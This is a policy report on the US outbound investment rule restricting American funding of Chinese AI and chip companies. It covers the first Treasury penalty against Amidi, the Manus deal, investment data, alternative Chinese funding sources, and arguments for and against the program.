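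The Treasury does not penalize every violation. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists what the department may weigh, including harm to national security, whether the investor acted carelessly or deliberately, and whether it tried to hide anything. Investors can receive more lenient treatment by reporting their own violations before the Treasury finds out. A disclosure generally does not count as voluntary if someone else has already told the government, or if an employee made it without senior management's approval.

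Enforcement began within months of the rule taking effect, although Trump had ordered a review of the program. Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025) said the Treasury was already pursuing possible violators in May 2025. Torres Trade Law wrote in *Outbound Enforcement Has Started* that it had heard several reports of officials asking venture capital and private equity firms about their deals.

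The Treasury's first penalty under the program was a $200,000 fine for failing to report a small investment. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The fund was a subsidiary of Amidi, LLC, an American company that is also the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center. Amidi had to report the deal because it controlled the fund. The Treasury found the investment through routine monitoring of the market, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) reports that the department imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October.

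Amidi paid more than twice what its fund had invested. The legal maximum was the fixed sum, because it was larger than twice the value of the deal ($184,956), and the fine was about 53% of that maximum. Based on the Treasury's estimate of the paperwork, the fine was also at least 13 times the cost of preparing the missing report.

The Amidi case gives small investors a strong reason to file, and it shows that the Treasury will hold an American parent responsible for a deal that its Chinese subsidiary made in China. It is weaker evidence of how well the program stops dangerous investments, because Noematrix's work fits the reportable category for AI that controls robots, and Amidi could legally have made the same investment if it had filed the form.

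Under the 2026 proposal, Amidi would have had to prevent the deal instead of reporting it, because the investment was above the $50,000 minimum. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, told the Associated Press that he expected the eventual changes to be "more enforcement-minded".

### The Manus deal

In the spring of 2025 the California venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks such as research. News outlets soon reported that the Treasury was asking Benchmark about the investment. The maximum civil penalty for a violation in a deal of that size is $150 million. The reported inquiry had produced no fine by July 2026, when Amidi received the first penalty under the program.

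Whether the rule covered the investment depends partly on whether Manus developed an AI system. Its agent relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so that depends on whether Manus substantively modified any of them.

Whether the rule covered an investment in Manus also depended on the company's ties to China. A foreign holding company would not have put Manus outside the rule if its managers ran it from China, if Chinese citizens owned at least half of it, or if most of its spending went through a Chinese subsidiary that did listed work. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore later in 2025. The move could affect later investments but would not excuse an earlier one, because coverage depends on what the investor knew at the time of the deal. Later investors would still have to check who owned the company and where it spent its money.

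Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus. As an American company, Meta also had to comply with the outbound rule, but that is easier with a full purchase than with a minority stake. The buyout exception applies if the buyer acquires every Chinese-held interest and the acquired company then has none of the ties that would make it a covered foreign person. China's investment controls were a separate obstacle.

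The 2026 proposal would widen the tests of control and principal place of business, so it would be harder for a company to avoid the rule by moving its head office while people in China still direct it. Investors would still have to decide whether a company like Manus develops AI or only uses it.

The proposal would also make American executives at foreign firms report any notifiable deals they direct. At present, the partner in Hong Kong can approve such a deal without anyone telling the Treasury. From these reports, the Treasury would probably learn more about investment in chips than in AI, since it would become illegal for her to direct most of the AI deals she is now allowed to approve.

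## Whether the program slows Chinese AI

The program slows Chinese AI only if American investment has fallen, the rule caused at least part of the fall, and Chinese companies could not replace what they lost. The evidence is strongest for the first condition and weakest for the third. American investment has clearly fallen, but much of the fall happened before the rule existed, and Chinese AI companies have since raised large sums elsewhere.

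### How far American investment has fallen

The best-known count of American investment comes from *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, which Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong published in February 2023 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched the business database Crunchbase for investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, and found that 167 American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals, or 17%. Those deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, 37% of everything Chinese AI companies raised in that period.

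The $40.2 billion is the full size of every round that an American joined, including what Chinese and other investors paid. Weinstein and Luong could not tell how much of it was American. Among deals without Americans, the study found that Chinese investors alone accounted for 71% of the money and 92% of the deals. Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms* mistakenly reported that 71% of all the money and 92% of all the deals involved no Americans, which is impossible if Americans joined deals worth 37% of the money.

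Weinstein and Luong concluded that the government could not yet measure these flows and recommended a pilot program to collect data. Biden signed his order six months later. Luong then took the findings to a commission that advises Congress on China. In her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Luong, 2024), she urged the Treasury to define the program's scope carefully.

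In July 2023, as part of its own inquiry, the House Select Committee on China wrote to four venture capital firms that were among the leading American investors in Chinese AI, according to public data: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and Walden International. It later added Sequoia Capital to the inquiry. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) found that the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies. More than $1.9 billion of this went to AI companies that the committee linked to the Chinese military or human rights abuses, and at least $1.2 billion went to chip companies. The committee also found internal memos in which a start-up's usefulness to the Chinese state was a selling point.

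These totals describe a few large investors over many years. The committee itself called the five firms a "small sample size", according to Chief Investment Officer's *US Venture Capital Firms' China Investments Scrutinized by Congress*. ByteDance, best known for its video apps, including TikTok, received more than $1 billion of the AI money (Li 2024, *US Lawmakers Accuse Five VCs of Investing in China's AI*), or about half of the AI total.

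Two of the five firms had begun to split up before the committee reported. Sequoia announced in June 2023 that its Chinese arm would become a separate firm, HongShan, and GGV announced in September that it would separate its American and Asian businesses. Americans may still fund the Chinese business after a split. HongShan still had American backers in February 2024, according to ABS News Service's *American Firms Invested $1 Billion in Chinese Chips, Lawmakers Find* (2024), and the current rule exempts money committed before 2025.

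Other data show a steep decline. S&P Global's *US-backed funding rounds in China fall to lowest in a decade* (2024) reports that rounds with American venture investors totaled $8.26 billion in 2022, $3.93 billion in 2023 and $280 million in the first quarter of 2024. In the first quarter of 2025, just after the rule took effect, Americans accounted for less than 2% of the $6.9 billion that Chinese technology start-ups raised, or under $140 million, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025). Benchmark's investment in Manus a few weeks later was worth more than half of that quarter's American total.

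The newest figures for AI alone cover all foreign investors. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), which uses PitchBook data on private investment, reports that deals with foreign participants peaked at 9% to 10% of the value of Chinese AI venture deals between 2018 and 2021. The share fell to 3.7% in 2023, recovered to 7.1% in 2025 and reached 21.6% in the first months of 2026, when a few very large rounds could have raised it substantially. Foreign participation rose after the American rule took effect, but the figures don't separate out how much of the increase came from American investors.

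PitchBook's peak for *all* foreign investors is far below CSET's 37% for American investors, so the two databases evidently count different things. Following one source over time is safer than comparing the two.

### Did the rule cause the retreat?

The rule does not appear to have started the decline in American investment in China. American venture investment there fell from $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019, according to Rhodium Group figures that Park reports in *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter*. Biden signed his order in 2023, and it had no binding force until January 2025. In December 2023 the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *US Outbound Investment Screening Programme Targeting Investments in Chinese Tech Companies* predicted little effect on Chinese technology, partly because American investors were already leaving.

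Investors can react to a rule before it takes effect, though. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment and an associate at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, argues that the 2023 order sped up the retreat because many international firms spun off their Chinese businesses, shrank them or left in anticipation. The two best-known splits only partly support this argument. Sequoia announced its split two months before the order, while GGV's came after both the order and the committee's letter, so congressional pressure may have mattered as much as the coming rule.

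Investors also had other reasons to leave China. In 2021 Beijing fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion, then opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi around the time of its New York listing. Didi later left the exchange. Meanwhile, Washington was threatening to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges in a dispute over audits. Venture investors usually get their money back when a company lists or is bought, so these events made Chinese start-ups less attractive whether or not Americans could legally fund them.

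Chinese investors pulled back too, which an American rule cannot directly explain. Chinese start-ups had raised $26 billion in 2024 by September, more than 82% below the 2021 peak, according to Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024). The comparison exaggerates the drop because it sets part of a year against a full one, but funds that invest in yuan shrank along with those that invest in dollars. Across Asia, venture investors made fewer deals in 2024 than in any year of the previous decade, according to Gordon's *Venture capital continued its slump in 2024* (2025).

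A better test would compare Chinese sectors that the current rule covers with similar ones it leaves out, such as biotechnology, before and after 2023. No published study appears to have done this. Such a study would need to account for the worldwide AI boom, which began around the same time as Biden's order and drew money into the covered sector for unrelated reasons.

S&P Global's figures allow a very rough comparison between technology and other sectors. The value of funding rounds with American investors in technology, media and telecommunications fell by about 80% between 2022 and 2023, from roughly $3.3 billion to $653 million. In all other sectors it fell by only a third, but one $2 billion deal for a clothing company accounts for most of that difference. Without that deal, the other sectors fell by 74%, which suggests that American investors were pulling back from nearly everything,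 and only slightly faster from technology.

The closest academic work concerns the trade war that began in 2018. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) compares how venture investment changed in Chinese industries more and less exposed to the trade war. Independent funds cut back more in the more exposed industries, partly because start-ups there had become less likely to be sold or listed successfully. Government funds did not cut back. Political conflict can evidently drive private investors away even without a ban on investing.

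The rule may have had more effect by keeping American investors from returning to Chinese AI. The sector became far more attractive after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country's AI Prowess Rises* describes American venture capitalists making weekslong trips to meet Chinese founders. Some would presumably have invested if they could. Nobody has estimated how much they would have invested, and since April 2026 Beijing's own restrictions on American money have made the rule's effect even harder to isolate.

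### Where Chinese companies get their money

DeepSeek built its best-known models without venture capital. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the work. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips for V3's final training run would have cost about $5.6 million, a figure that excludes salaries and earlier experiments. Tng and George list a $700 million round for DeepSeek in August 2025, after it had become famous.

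Most start-ups have no hedge fund behind them, and the Chinese state has supplied the missing money for many. Government "guidance funds", which channel public money into favored industries, have raised commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, according to Wang. In 2024 state bodies provided 82% of new money paid into Chinese venture funds. Beijing set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for AI in January 2025, and a national venture fund of 100 billion yuan less than a year later.

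Gulf investors have been another source of capital. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu.

Companies can also raise money from the public. Zhipu, its rival MiniMax and the chip designers Biren and Iluvatar CoreX all listed in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026 and together raised $2.4 billion. For comparison, PitchBook counted $10.5 billion of venture investment in all Chinese AI companies in 2025. Americans may buy these companies' shares, including Zhipu's, even though the rule bars them from funding Zhipu privately. Buying from another shareholder gives Zhipu no cash, but demand for its shares helps the company sell new ones.

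Overall, Chinese AI does not look short of money. Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* reports that Chinese AI companies raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Funding has been especially strong in robotics, where China had passed the US by August 2026, according to Liao (2026) in *China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom*.

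American AI companies raised $194 billion of venture capital in 2025, compared with $13.9 billion for Chinese ones (OECD 2026). These figures leave out what Alibaba and other large Chinese companies spend on their own models, but the gap is so wide that Chinese start-ups could surely use more money. American investors would probably not have closed much of the gap even without the program. The funding rounds that CSET counted totaled less than $6 billion a year on average, including money from non-American investors.

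### Chips, money and advice

Many analysts think Chinese labs are shorter on chips than on money. Extra money helps a lab less when it cannot legally buy the best chips. The Commerce Department began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats those controls as a decisive shift because they directly targeted computing hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the controls.

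The two policies also work together. China is responding to the chip controls by making its own chips, and its AI chip start-ups raised $1.6 billion in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. The Outbound program bars Americans from financing the most advanced of these companies. This may be the strongest argument for the program, since helping a Chinese firm replace Nvidia would directly undermine the export controls. But state bodies and large corporations are especially active in funding Chinese chips, so the loss of American investors may not matter much there either.

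Wang argues that the supply of funding is "not the binding constraint" on Chinese AI. She thinks the outbound rule may slow the industry slightly but is unlikely to change the outcome. She says governments that want to influence the outcome should restrict Chinese companies' access to foreign customers. She grants that the rule still cuts off the intangible benefits that worried Biden.

As an example of such a benefit, Luong cites Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company that received money from a state-backed fund in Zhuhai after Intel's venture arm invested. Luong takes this as a sign that a well-known American investor can vouch for a company's quality. This is only one case, and the Zhuhai fund might have invested anyway. But the mechanism is plausible for young companies with no track record, and venture-stage deals made up 91% of the American-backed deals in the CSET study.

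State money is also a poor substitute in some ways. Luong describes waste and corruption in the guidance funds, and quotes market researchers who found regions setting up AI funds with few local AI companies to invest in. According to Wang, local officials want results before their next posting, often within three to five years. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, such as a listing date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable, which is a good reason to avoid long, risky research.

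Much of the American expertise is already in China. HongShan's partners can use what they learned at Sequoia, and visiting Americans can still give advice.

Any damage to Chinese AI from losing American investors is hard to see in its products. Wang reports that in February 2026 Chinese models processed more text than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But that measures popularity, which depends a lot on low prices, and nobody knows how Chinese labs would have done with American investment.

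### Allies and Beijing

If only the United States restricts investment, European or Japanese investors can take the Americans' place. The G7 leaders agreed in May 2023 that controls on outbound investment "could be important" alongside export controls, but this did not commit any of them to act. In January 2025 the European Commission asked EU countries to review their companies' investments in foreign AI, chip and quantum work since 2021, but the request was not binding. Britain can review some outbound deals under its general investment-security law, but as of early 2025 neither it nor Japan had a program like the Treasury's.

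Taiwan began restricting investment in China much earlier than the United States and has gone much further. For decades, its companies have needed government approval to invest in mainland China, and it has long limited how advanced their chip plants there can be.

The COINS Act directs the executive branch to encourage other countries to adopt similar controls. Rhodium Group expects the administration to use its trade agreements to press for this, partly because the proposed biotechnology ban would otherwise cause American drug companies to lose Chinese deals to European rivals.

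China protested Biden's order in 2023 and the final rule in 2024, but its later actions have been more consequential. In April 2026, after Meta agreed to buy Manus, Chinese regulators told several private technology companies, including the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to refuse American money unless the government approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Reuters adds that regulators had decided on similar limits for ByteDance. China also blocked the Manus purchase.

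A broader Chinese regulation followed in mid-2026. It lets officials review overseas investments and technology transfers on national security grounds, and it covers sending experts abroad or training people there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). It mainly targets Chinese companies that might move technology or staff out of Beijing's reach, as Manus did.

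China's restrictions complicate the case for the American rule. If American investors were as valuable to Chinese AI as Biden assumed in his order, Beijing would be giving up a lot by turning them away. It may be doing so because it fears losing its best companies more than it values the investors' help. Either way, repealing the American rule would no longer be enough to reopen the market.

### Too weak, or self-defeating?

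Supporters can defend the rule without claiming that it slows Chinese AI, and this more modest case is much easier to make. Bessent's stated aim for the 2026 proposal is to stop adversaries "from using U.S. investment to develop critical technologies", as Stan (2026) reports in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*. A government can reasonably refuse to let its citizens profit from a rival's weapons programs even if the rival finds other backers. Craig Singleton told the Associated Press that the proposal "sends an important signal to markets" that Washington is watching where the money goes.

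Critics who find the program too weak focus on what it leaves out. The House committee wanted to restrict investment in any company the government had flagged for ties to the Chinese military or forced labor, whatever its technology. The CSET study recommended adding privately held companies to the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. The exception for public securities has also looked more generous since the Hong Kong listings.

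Others think the program does too much harm for what it achieves. In CNN's *US investment curbs deal 'major blow' to Chinese startups*, Edith Yeung, a partner at the Silicon Valley firm Race Capital, called Biden's order a "major blow" to American venture capital as well as Chinese start-ups. Rhodium Group warns that the 2026 proposal's new reporting duty could make American executives a liability for the foreign companies that employ them.

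The most serious criticism is that the investment limits push China to become self-sufficient faster. Luong raised this in 2024, and Wang writes that American efforts to curb the industry accelerated Chinese state spending. But Wang's main example is the AI fund of January 2025, which Beijing created days after Washington tightened its export controls on chips. China had made technological self-reliance a goal long before the export controls or the investment limits, and the export controls made that goal far more urgent than the loss of American venture capital did.
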